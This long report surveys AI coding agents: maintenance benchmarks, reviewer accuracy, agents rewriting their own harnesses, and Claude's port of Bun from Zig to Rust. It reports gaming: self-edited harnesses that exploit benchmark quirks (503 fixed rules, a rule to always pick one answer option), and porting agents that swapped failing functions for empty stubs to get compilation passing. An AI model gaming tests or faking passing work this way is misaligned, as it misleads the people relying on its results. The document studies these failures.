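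Mistakes in the agents' earlier code explained nearly all of the gap. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9 per cent of the changes built on them ended with everything working. When the agent-written code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on it than on the developers' code, which could be chance. Cuadron and Gupta also found little difference on code that had passed every test. Agents did about one point worse on their own code than on the developers'.

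These sequences may be too short for bad design to do much harm. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied design more directly by having agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them as new requirements arrived, for 196 stages in all. The benchmark specified only what each program had to do, so the agents had to build on their own designs. Complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions in 77 per cent of the runs, and the share of wasteful or duplicated lines rose in 75.5 per cent. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the model wrote nearly identical branches for seven options instead of using shared code.

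Human projects deteriorate too, but more slowly. The share of wasteful or duplicated lines was 2.3 times as high in the agents' code as in 473 open-source repositories, and it grew more than six times as fast per stage as it did per sampled change in the human projects. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents were building new programs while many of the human projects were already mature.

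It is less clear that the untidiness caused failures. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code cut the concentration of complexity in its code by more than half, but the share of stages at which the code passed every test, old and new, fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. If bad structure had been the main obstacle, tidier code should have raised that share. The result could be different over years of changes, and untidy code is also harder for people to review.

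Newer models have barely improved on this benchmark. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 16.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 14.3. Most of the failures are not regressions, so these scores don't necessarily contradict the models' progress on chains of 20 requests. GPT-6 Astra passed only 31.6 per cent of the stages even when the older tests didn't count. The hidden tests include edge cases that an agent has to infer from a prose description, so a low score partly reflects how hard it is to guess what the customer wants.

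### Whether agents can supply the missing checks

An agent working alone has to notice its own mistakes, and current models are poor at this. Cuadron and Gupta found that writing their own tests barely reduced the number of mistakes agents missed. Neither changing the harness nor asking another model to review the work helped. Ten models each judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and were right 53 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The Claude models and three Chinese models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong code. OpenAI's models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct code.

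This is much worse than one might expect from Anthropic's reviewer, which would have caught a third of the bugs that caused incidents. But the two figures are hard to compare, because Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a reviewer can catch more bugs simply by objecting to more changes.

Even a little outside help makes a difference. In another version of the experiment, the agent received one message saying that verification had failed, with no details, and one chance to repair the code. The average share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 per cent, and successfully repaired code caused no more trouble later than code that had been right the first time. But the repairs broke other things, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Naming the failed test helped more than repeating that something was wrong.

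Even when every failure was reported, about 41 per cent of the chains ended with something broken. Detecting a failure is not enough if the agent can't find its cause. A maintainer would usually undo the change, but the experiment carried every change forward. Automatic rollback would keep the code working but leave some requests undone, including any that later work might depend on.

Agents also break things when they can see the failing tests. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 stretches of real development, averaging 233 days and 71 changes each. One agent studies the failing tests and writes requirements, and another changes the code, for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half. This standard is stricter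 than requiring a working program at the end, because a regression counts even if the agents soon repair it. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company.

### Environments, dependencies and live faults

These benchmarks leave out much of adaptive maintenance, although keeping dependencies fixed makes results repeatable. Cuadron and Gupta froze every package's version, Chen and colleagues chose periods in which a project's dependencies had not changed, and Pan and colleagues excluded changes that only updated dependencies.

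*EnvPilot* (2026) tests whether agents can set up a software environment, using 112 tasks in nine programming languages. The agent has to install the project and run at least one of its own test suites. Some older tests only required the installation to finish without an error, which doesn't show that the program runs. EnvPilot also uses a fixed version of each project's code so that later changes don't affect the results. *DeployBench* (2026) is harder. The agent starts with a bare Linux machine and has to get research software running that scientists wrote years ago for older systems. Much of the work of keeping an AI company's experiments reproducible is similar.

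*Update from Hell* (2026) tests agents on package upgrades that break a project in ways not obvious from the new version number. In each task, a hidden test fails at first, and the researchers confirmed that passing it requires both upgrading the package and repairing the project's own code. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark of 54 workflow tasks in which environment set-up and dependency problems were prominent reasons agents failed.

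Faults in running systems are harder to turn into a test. A crash in a large system may depend on traffic, hardware and what thousands of other jobs are doing at the time, and researchers can rarely reproduce all of that. OpenAI's set of 41 bugs from its own research comes close to such a test, but a person had already found each bug and knew the answer. The best evidence on these faults therefore comes from companies' accounts of their own work.

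### Anthropic's record on open-ended work

In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in Claude Code, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

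Such a large rise probably reflects real progress. Anthropic had already reported that success on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the judge may count a mistake that nobody has noticed as a success, and unnoticed mistakes do the most damage in long runs. A judge that reads a whole session has more evidence, such as the user's complaints, than the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment had, but it can't detect a fault that appears a month later. The mix of tasks may also have changed as engineers learned what to delegate, and Anthropic warns that such changes can cause short-term swings.

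A session can also go well because a person is steering it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The study required verifiable evidence of success, such as passing tests or committed work, which is a better standard than a judge's opinion alone, but it did not measure how well the code held up afterward.

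Claude's two-hour diagnosis of the upgrade that crashed Anthropic's training jobs belongs to this hardest category. It shows that an agent can trace a fault through a large running system after a dependency problem. None of the benchmarks of continuous change test this ability. Claude had an advantage that it wouldn't have with a less obvious fault, because the crashes were impossible to miss and it could see after each change whether they continued. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude investigated an incident and found nothing, or blamed the wrong cause.

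The 800 fixes of April 2026 are stronger evidence in some ways. Anthropic could count errors on its live service, so the thousandfold drop does not depend on a model's opinion. The fixes also show that an agent can work through a large backlog of maintenance with one engineer overseeing it. But they all addressed a single class of errors, which somebody had already identified and could easily count. Many of the fixes may have been alike, and a few may account for most of the drop.

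Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 800 fixes caused a new fault, which is the number that matters most for long-term upkeep. At a mistake rate of 3 per cent, about 24 of them would have. The true number could be far lower, since the fixes were probably much smaller than the requests in Cuadron and Gupta's chains and the engineer may have caught some bad ones.

### A test of steady upkeep

Researchers would have to run a long trial to show that agents can keep a codebase steady without human repair. Agents would do all the upkeep on several programs that people use, including upgrades, releases and rollbacks, for at least six months. The researchers would plant some faults, including ones that cause no obvious failure, and nobody would fix the code or tell the agents that something was wrong. Human teams would maintain similar programs for comparison, because their code has faults too.

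The agents would succeed if they removed the planted faults about as fast as the human teams did, the number of open faults stopped growing, and new changes were as likely to work at the end as at the beginning. Pan and colleagues' method could check the last condition by having a fresh agent make the same change to two versions of the code, the one the agents left and one that people had maintained.

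Showing that agents have a low fault rate would take many changes. If they made 100 independent changes without a lasting fault, their true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Being 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 changes in a row without a lasting fault, for example 100 changes in each of 30 projects. At the rate implied for Opus 5.5 working without outside checks, 3,000 changes would introduce about 90 lasting faults.

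## Can agents improve themselves by rewriting their own code?

Those tests had agents maintain other people's software. An agent's own harness is also a codebase, usually a much smaller one, and since 2025 several research groups have had agents rewrite their own harnesses without changing the model. These experiments are the closest anyone outside the AI companies has come to testing self-improvement directly. Most of them use a coding benchmark to decide which changes to keep, so they also show whether a coding score reliably indicates how well an agent can improve itself.

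### The self-editing loop

The experiments mostly follow the same steps.

1. Run the agent on a set of benchmark tasks and record its score.
2. Have the agent read its logs, especially those from tasks it failed.
3. Have it propose a change to its harness, such as a better tool for editing files.
4. Have it make the change in a copy of its own code.
5. Run the new version on benchmark tasks.
6. Keep or discard the new version, choose which version to edit next, and repeat.

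The agent does steps 2 to 4. A program the agent can't edit does the rest, so people still decide what counts as an improvement.

Robeyns and colleagues ran their Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) through 15 rounds of self-improvement, mostly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the best version so far edited the agent's code. Half of a version's rating came from its benchmark scores and a quarter each from low cost and speed. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17 per cent to 53 per cent by round 14. The whole run cost about 7,000 dollars.

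The agent mostly gave itself ordinary programming tools. At first it could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, so it soon built tools that replaced just the relevant lines. In round nine it added a program that finds where Python code defines a given name, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27 to 47 per cent.

Progress was uneven. The score fell to 27 per cent in round 13, just before the record of 53 per cent. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of 16 scores is probably partly due to luck. But the first four versions averaged about 18 per cent and the last seven about 45 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

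SICA gained little on mathematics and science questions. One of its models, o3-mini, by itself scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two question sets, while the whole agent averaged 76 per cent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps in the harness interrupted the model's own reasoning.

### An archive of past agents

A search that always edits the best version so far can get stuck if that version is a dead end. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by keeping old versions available to edit. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on a benchmark instead.

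The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of every version of its coding agent that runs and can still edit code. A version's chance of being the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent reads its own logs, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of itself. The new version attempts ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. Only the strongest versions are tested on a set of 200.

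Over 80 rounds, DGM's best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent learned to view and edit parts of files, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model pick the best attempt. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around 22,000 dollars. Two ancestors of the best version had scored lower than their parents, so a search that edited only the top scorer would have abandoned that line.

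Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM with parts removed. Without the archive, each round edited the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. In another run, the original agent did all the editing, and scores rose early but soon levelled off. This is the most direct evidence that gains from self-editing can compound, because the run differed from the full DGM only in whether improved agents did the editing. But the original agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, so its descendants may have gained most of their advantage from tools that any modern harness already has.

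The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the original harness solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23 to 33 per cent. The harness evolved on SWE-bench also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes chosen only for their benchmark scores could introduce security holes or unintended behaviour.

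### Whether a good score predicts good descendants

SICA and DGM both rest on the assumption that a version that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found the link was weak.

They borrowed the biological term "clade", which means an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

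`CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in C(a) ]`

Here *C(a)* is the clade of agent *a* when the budget runs out, *U(a′)* is the benchmark score of clade member *a′*, and *E* is the average over all the ways the search might go. Wang and colleagues prove that a search given every agent's CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses none of the budget.

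No search can know CMP in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling test results across the clade:

`estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade`

Suppose two versions have each attempted 20 tasks and produced three children, which have also attempted 20 tasks each.

| Version | Own passes | Children's passes | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
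| A | 14 | 8, 9 and 9 | 40 of 80, or 50% |
| B | 10 | 12, 13 and 13 | 48 of 80, or 60% |

A has the highest score of the eight versions, so a search that picks the highest scorer would edit it again, although its children averaged only 43 per cent. A may have been lucky in its tests, or its code may be hard to extend. B's children averaged 63 per cent, so B is the better parent and HGM would favour it. HGM would also consider B's children, judging each by its own score alone until it has children. HGM adds some randomness to its choices so that versions with few test results are still sometimes chosen.

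To compare the two guides, Wang and colleagues ran all three systems. They then calculated how closely the number each system had used to judge a version correlated with the best score among that version's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Guide to a version's potential | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score, in DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 |
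| Its own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Pooled score of its clade, in HGM | 0.778 | 0.626 |

On SWE-bench, the guide accounts for 8 per cent of the variation for DGM, 20 per cent for SICA and 61 per cent for HGM, as measured by the squared correlation.

HGM's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. The figures give more weight to versions with more test results, and without that weighting the SWE-bench correlations are much closer together, at 0.406, 0.444 and 0.512. HGM's prediction was also easier to make. Its estimate left out the version's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, but it included other descendants, and it is easier to predict how well a version's descendants will do after seeing results from some of them. Using those results is a sensible way to run a search, but it doesn't help anyone judge a new agent that has no descendants.

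The weak correlations for DGM and SICA matter more for the debate about benchmarks. Editing one's own harness is a coding task, so a coding score should predict success at it better than at most other parts of self-maintenance. The correlations are weak partly because many versions attempted only a few dozen tasks, which made their scores noisy. The versions in each search also used the same models, so their coding skill varied much less than it does between a weak model and a strong one. The result is good evidence against using small score differences to choose which agent will improve itself best, but it does not show that scores are useless for comparing models.

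HGM's own improvements were modest. With 800 task attempts each, SICA raised the same starting agent's score on the 60 tasks from 40 to 50 per cent, DGM raised it to 53.3 and HGM to 56.7. The highest and lowest results differ by only four tasks, and SICA began to hit repeated errors before it had used half its budget. HGM used less than half as much processor time as DGM. GPT-5 did the editing while the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks, so a stronger model was partly designing a harness for a weaker one.

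In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from another version of SWE-bench that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. SWE-agent, a harness designed by people, scored 39.6 per cent with the same model.

These systems improve the agent but not the procedure for finding improvements. In DGM, researchers wrote that procedure by hand. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends DGM so that agents can edit the procedure too.

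### Agents that change during a task, or without a benchmark

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey, traces this line of work from Gödel Agent through DGM and HGM to Live-SWE-agent, which has no separate search. Live-SWE-agent starts each task with a harness of about 100 lines that can only run commands. After every step, a message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. If so, it writes and uses one, which it can revise later in the task but doesn't keep afterward. One such tool edits files and warns the agent when it can't find the text to replace, whereas the standard command leaves the file unchanged without reporting an error.

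With GPT-5 mini, Live-SWE-agent solved 65 per cent of the 60 tasks on which HGM had solved 56.7 per cent. The benefit of making tools depended heavily on the model. In a test on 50 tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 62 to 76 per cent, but GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model, got stuck in loops and fell from 44 to 14 per cent. Models therefore seem to need a minimum level of skill to benefit. Above that level, the link between skill and benefit is less clear. On the full benchmark, four models from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3 Pro each gained 3 to 5 points, and the strongest did not gain the most.

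*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a method for agents to improve themselves without using benchmark scores to choose changes. An agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, compares the seven programs, and writes a new version that combines the parts that work well together. Automatic checks confirm that the program runs. Several of the researchers had also worked on HGM.

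Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they compared the three methods on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which DGM and HGM had used to choose their versions. They then compared the methods on two benchmarks that none of them had used.

| | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
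| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks they had practised on and almost nothing elsewhere. ELITE did nearly as well on SWE-Bench Pro and also improved somewhat on the other benchmarks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the contrast was smaller, and HGM gained 6 to 8 points on the benchmarks it had not practised on. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to pick the highest-scoring of the seven programs, it reached 91.7 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro but did worse than the original method on the other two benchmarks. That was a single run, but it fits the idea that selecting by score tailors an agent to the benchmark used for scoring.

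An agent may be able to choose its own improvements by reading code, but it still needs outside checks to stop it from installing a broken version of itself. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's automatic checks, its average score across the three benchmarks fell from 76 to 52 per cent, well below where it had started.

### How much of the gain comes from a weak start

Self-editing agents usually begin with a deliberately simple harness, which leaves plenty of easy improvements to make. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks in DGM's starting harness and 46 per cent in the 100-line harness that Live-SWE-agent starts from. The samples of tasks differed, but the scores suggest that roughly two-thirds of DGM's rise from 19 to 59.5 per cent brought its harness up to the level of a very simple one written by people.

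HGM's longer run looks similar. The same 100-line harness scored 59.8 per cent with GPT-5 mini on the full benchmark without self-editing. HGM took 8,000 task attempts to go from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, less than two points higher. ELITE's agent also had basic faults to repair. In the sixth round it fixed a command tool that did not report whether a command had failed and timed out on very long output.

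Stronger models tend to gain less from self-editing because there is less to fix. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that harness editing raised the scores of small Qwen models by 8 to 33 points on the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from editing its own harness. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, however, Claude Opus 5.5 started from an established harness called mini-swe-agent and improved from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. It also gained 8 and 6 points on the two unused benchmarks. This is the best evidence that self-editing can still help a leading model, but it comes from one run on small sets of tasks, and the starting harness was a newer version of the deliberately minimal one that Live-SWE-agent started from.

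### Learning the test and making more attempts

An edited harness can also score higher because it exploits quirks of the benchmark, or because it simply uses more computing power. Ding and colleagues separated these causes by running two extra versions. They gave the original harness as much computing power as the edited one used, and they removed any shortcuts they could find from the edited harness. The total gain then splits into three parts:

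`total gain = loss from removing shortcuts + gain from extra computing + remainder`

Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and editing method, and 21 of them showed a clear gain. On average, shortcuts explained 54 per cent of the gain and extra computing explained 14 per cent. Better design could account for at most the remaining third or so, because some shortcuts may have escaped notice.

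Some of the shortcuts were blatant. In a test where the agent does household tasks in a simulated home, one edited harness grew to 503 lines of fixed rules and solved every task in the search without calling the language model. In a set of 35 mathematics questions, 21 shared an unusual answer option that was always correct. All three editing methods detected this pattern and added an instruction for the agent to choose that option.

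Results on SWE-bench looked better, because shortcuts and extra computing explained little of the gain for most models. But two of the four Qwen models edited with one method did worse than before on SWE-bench tasks that weren't used in the search. So even when shortcuts and extra computing explain little of a gain, the improvement may not hold up on other tasks.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared agents that edit their own harness with the simplest alternative, trying each task several times. Both methods had five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the agents could see test results, picking a successful attempt out of five raised the average score of three models from 67.6 to 82 per cent, while editing the harness raised the single-attempt score only to 69.7 per cent. On 34 tasks kept out of the search,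 the edited and original harnesses both averaged 63.2 per cent.

The same researchers found a large benefit from self-editing on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. Starting from a well-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play and 77.5 when it could also write itself notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Opus 4.8 also gained when it started from Claude Code, a far more developed harness than mini-swe-agent, averaging 54.7 on five long games from the EdgeBench benchmark when it could edit the harness and 48.3 when it could not. A weak starting harness can't explain these gains, and both methods had the same budget in each comparison. However, the agents adapted the harness to each game separately, so the results show that self-editing helps with a new problem but don't show that it produces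 a better agent overall. Self-editing might also help an agent trace a fault in an unfamiliar training system, but a game gives constant feedback, which a training system may not.

### Whether the gains level off

In most published runs, agents that edit their own code gain less in later rounds than in early ones. If self-editing compounded, the later gains would be at least as large. In one ELITE run with DeepSeek, the first accepted change raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 60 to 81.7 per cent, and the next four added 5 points in total. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's gains levelled off after two to four rounds.

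These curves exaggerate the slowdown, because a score can't rise above 100 per cent and the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may lower the limit further. An agent at 85 per cent can gain little more on the benchmark, even if it has become a much better editor. Claude Opus 5.5 started higher and improved more steadily, from 71.7 to 73.3 per cent after one accepted change, 80 after three and 83.3 after six. DGM was still finding better versions late in its 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

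So far, agents seem to be working through a backlog of useful repairs rather than improving at an accelerating rate. The repairs are still worth making. An ELITE run with DeepSeek costs about 8 dollars, and an agent that can bring a poor harness up to standard for that amount can do a useful part of perfective maintenance.

### What a fixed model rules out

A better harness can give a model better information, more attempts and fewer chances to make mistakes with its tools, but it can't change the model's weights. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) sorted agents' failures by type and found that self-editing removed process failures, such as repeating the same steps without progress. Errors in the content of the work remained in both of the Qwen models it tested. The paper therefore proposes editing the harness first, then training the model on the remaining errors.

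*SIA* (2026) measured how much this second step adds. Its system could edit the harness of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and also train the model's weights. On a legal classification test, editing the harness raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50 per cent, and adding training raised it to 70.1. On a task of making a program run faster, harness edits alone achieved almost nothing, while the version with training produced a program about 12 times as fast. On a third task, removing noise from data, training contributed less than the harness edits.

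Replacing the model can also improve performance more than editing the harness. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, the improved harness did not consistently bring Sonnet 4.6 up to the level of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Present evidence therefore gives only limited support to the argument from coding skill. Self-editing agents have improved the harness, which is the easiest layer of the toolchain to change and the quickest to test. None of the harness-only experiments shows that an agent can improve the systems that train its model, where a single test may take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

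### An experiment on compounding

A convincing test would start from a harness that a company already uses with its best model, so that few easy repairs remain. The agent would edit it for at least 50 rounds in each of ten or more independent runs. Researchers would score the edited harnesses on a different kind of task from those used during editing, such as long chains of maintenance requests. For comparison, they would use the same amount of computing power on extra attempts with the original harness.

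That would show whether the agent had improved, but not whether it had become better at improving itself. To find out, researchers could run the same model in the harnesses from the first and last rounds, and have each agent make 100 separate changes to a third harness. If the later agent's changes raised the third harness's score by more, the agent would have become better at editing harnesses. Testing all 200 changes on 50 tasks each would take 10,000 attempts. At the 68 cents per task that Xia and colleagues paid with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would cost about $6,800, slightly less than SICA's original run.

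Researchers could repeat this with harnesses from the rounds in between. If editing skill rose throughout, self-editing would be compounding, at least for the harness. If it stopped rising after a few rounds, later gains would depend on better models. Rerunning the whole experiment with a stronger model would then show whether each new model allows another round of improvements or merely depends less on its harness.

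## How Claude rewrote Bun, the runtime under Claude Code

The self-editing experiments mostly changed only the harness. In May 2026 Claude changed the layer below the harness, rewriting Bun, the runtime that Claude Code runs on, in another programming language. The agents worked inside Claude Code, so they ran on the old Bun while writing its replacement. This is the closest real case so far of an agent maintaining its own toolchain. It is also unusually easy to check, because Bun is open source and anyone can read its code, tests and bug reports.

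Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year, starting in 2021. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles a program's files. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought the project in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) is the main account of the rewrite, and he has a stake in both Bun and Claude.

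### The memory bugs behind the port

A program has to free, or give back, memory it no longer needs. JavaScript does this automatically with a garbage collector, which frees data that nothing refers to any more. Sumner wrote Bun itself in Zig, a language in which the programmer frees memory by hand. Bun therefore handles both kinds of memory, and its programmers have to make sure it frees each piece exactly once, after every part of the program has finished with it. If they forget to free memory, the program leaks it. If the program frees the same memory twice, or uses memory it has already freed, it can crash or corrupt other data.

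Sumner lists 13 crashes and memory leaks that the team fixed in version 1.3.14 and calls them a small sample. One crash happened when a program reset a compression stream while Bun was still writing to it in the background. One leak lost about 6.5 kilobytes of memory every time a program called one function for encrypted connections. The team already ran its tests with a tool that detects memory errors, but it finds a bug only if a test triggers it.

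A Zig programmer writes the clean-up command at every place that needs it, while a Rust programmer writes it once for each type of data and the compiler inserts it wherever a value goes out of use. Rust's compiler also rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, unless the programmer switches off some of its protections with the keyword `unsafe`. Many of Bun's bugs would therefore show up as compiler errors before the program ran.

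Sumner had planned to enforce stricter rules within Zig, because he thought a rewrite would take a small team a year, with no fixes or new features in the meantime. He then decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do it. OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*, a Russian news report, also attributes the rewrite to disagreements with Zig's developers over AI-written code and to their willingness to change the language in ways that break existing programs.

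### Eleven days in May

Sumner chose to translate everything at once and leave tidying up for later. The translation was to be as literal as possible and keep the same architecture, so that people who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust code.

Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Claude then made a table of lifetimes, because Rust often requires code to state how long a piece of memory has to last, which Zig code doesn't record. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for each, and two other agents checked each proposal. Sumner read the guide and the table himself.

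The next step was a trial on three files. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for places where it departed from the Zig original or the guide, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, did not see the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Some of the bugs they caught during the port were the kind Sumner wanted to eliminate. In one, the new code handed a data pipe to an outside library to close. The library closes pipes a little later, but Rust would have freed the pipe's memory immediately, and the library would then have used that memory and freed it again. The code compiled without errors because the compiler can't check what an outside library will do.

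When Sumner started the same process on all 1,448 files, the agents began to undo each other's work within about two minutes because they were sharing one copy of the project in Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. One agent ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes, another brought a set of changes back, and a third discarded unsaved changes. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude forbid these commands in the instructions, and he split the work between four copies with 16 agents each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers checked every line, but none of the code worked yet.

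The next job was to make the program compile. Sumner wanted to divide it into about 100 parts that could compile separately, but many of them had circular dependencies. Once Claude had removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through them part by part, but some replaced a faulty function with an empty stand-in, which compiles and does nothing. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

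The agents then got Bun to start, got its commands working and went through the test suite. Some tests start thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk, and the machine crashed several times. On the project's automatic testing system, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code into the main project.

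| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Lines added by the port | 1,009,272 |
| Separate workflows | about 50 |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | about 165,000 dollars |
| Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand | three engineers for about a year |

The agents read about 113 tokens (short pieces of text) for every token they wrote, so most of the computing went into reading code, errors and instructions. The cost does not include Sumner's time or anything after the merge. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output, and when something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code himself.

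### Regressions from code that looked the same

By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so any code inside its parentheses always runs. In Rust, release builds, the versions that users receive, omit `debug_assert!` and any code inside it. One assertion in Bun contained a call that helped the development server update a web page while the programmer was editing it. In the Rust version, this feature worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in release builds.

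Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. Bun keeps a list of long file names, which the Zig version extended in blocks of 2,048. Claude wrote 64 instead, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects reached. It also exposed an old counting error from the Zig code. Rust's automatic checks crashed the program instead of letting it silently write into the wrong memory.

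Nineteen regressions in 1,448 files is about one per 76 files, a low rate for a translation at this speed, but it includes only the faults found before the first stable release. Sumner also counted 128 bugs in version 1.3.14 that the new version fixed. In the clearest case, the old Bun leaked about 3 megabytes every time a program used it to bundle a project. After 2,000 builds it was using 6,745 megabytes of memory, compared with 609 for the new version.

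### Whether the tests were enough

The most prominent critic was Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to catch those in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He argues that projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, as the developers of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, have done. He says Bun's team raced from feature to feature and ignored his advice.

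Kelley's argument about the tests is sound, though he had fallen out with Sumner long before and admits he was glad to see Bun leave Zig. The old bugs had survived because no test triggered them, and the 19 regressions were missed for the same reason. But the reviewers also checked the port by comparing the new code with the old, and the Rust compiler checked for memory errors that Zig's compiler did not.

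Kelley is also right that some of the advertised gains are weak evidence for Rust. The new version was 2 to 5 per cent faster in Sumner's benchmarks, largely because the compiler optimised code across languages when it joined the parts of the program together. Kelley says Zig already offered this. Much of the reduction in the program's size came from separate work that the team could have done in Zig. Sumner did not publish how long the new Bun takes to compile, and Kelley asked for the figure. He can rebuild the Zig compiler, which is about as large as the old Bun, in 16 seconds, and in less than a tenth of a second after a small edit. A slow compiler would be a real hindrance to agents, because they compile and test constantly.

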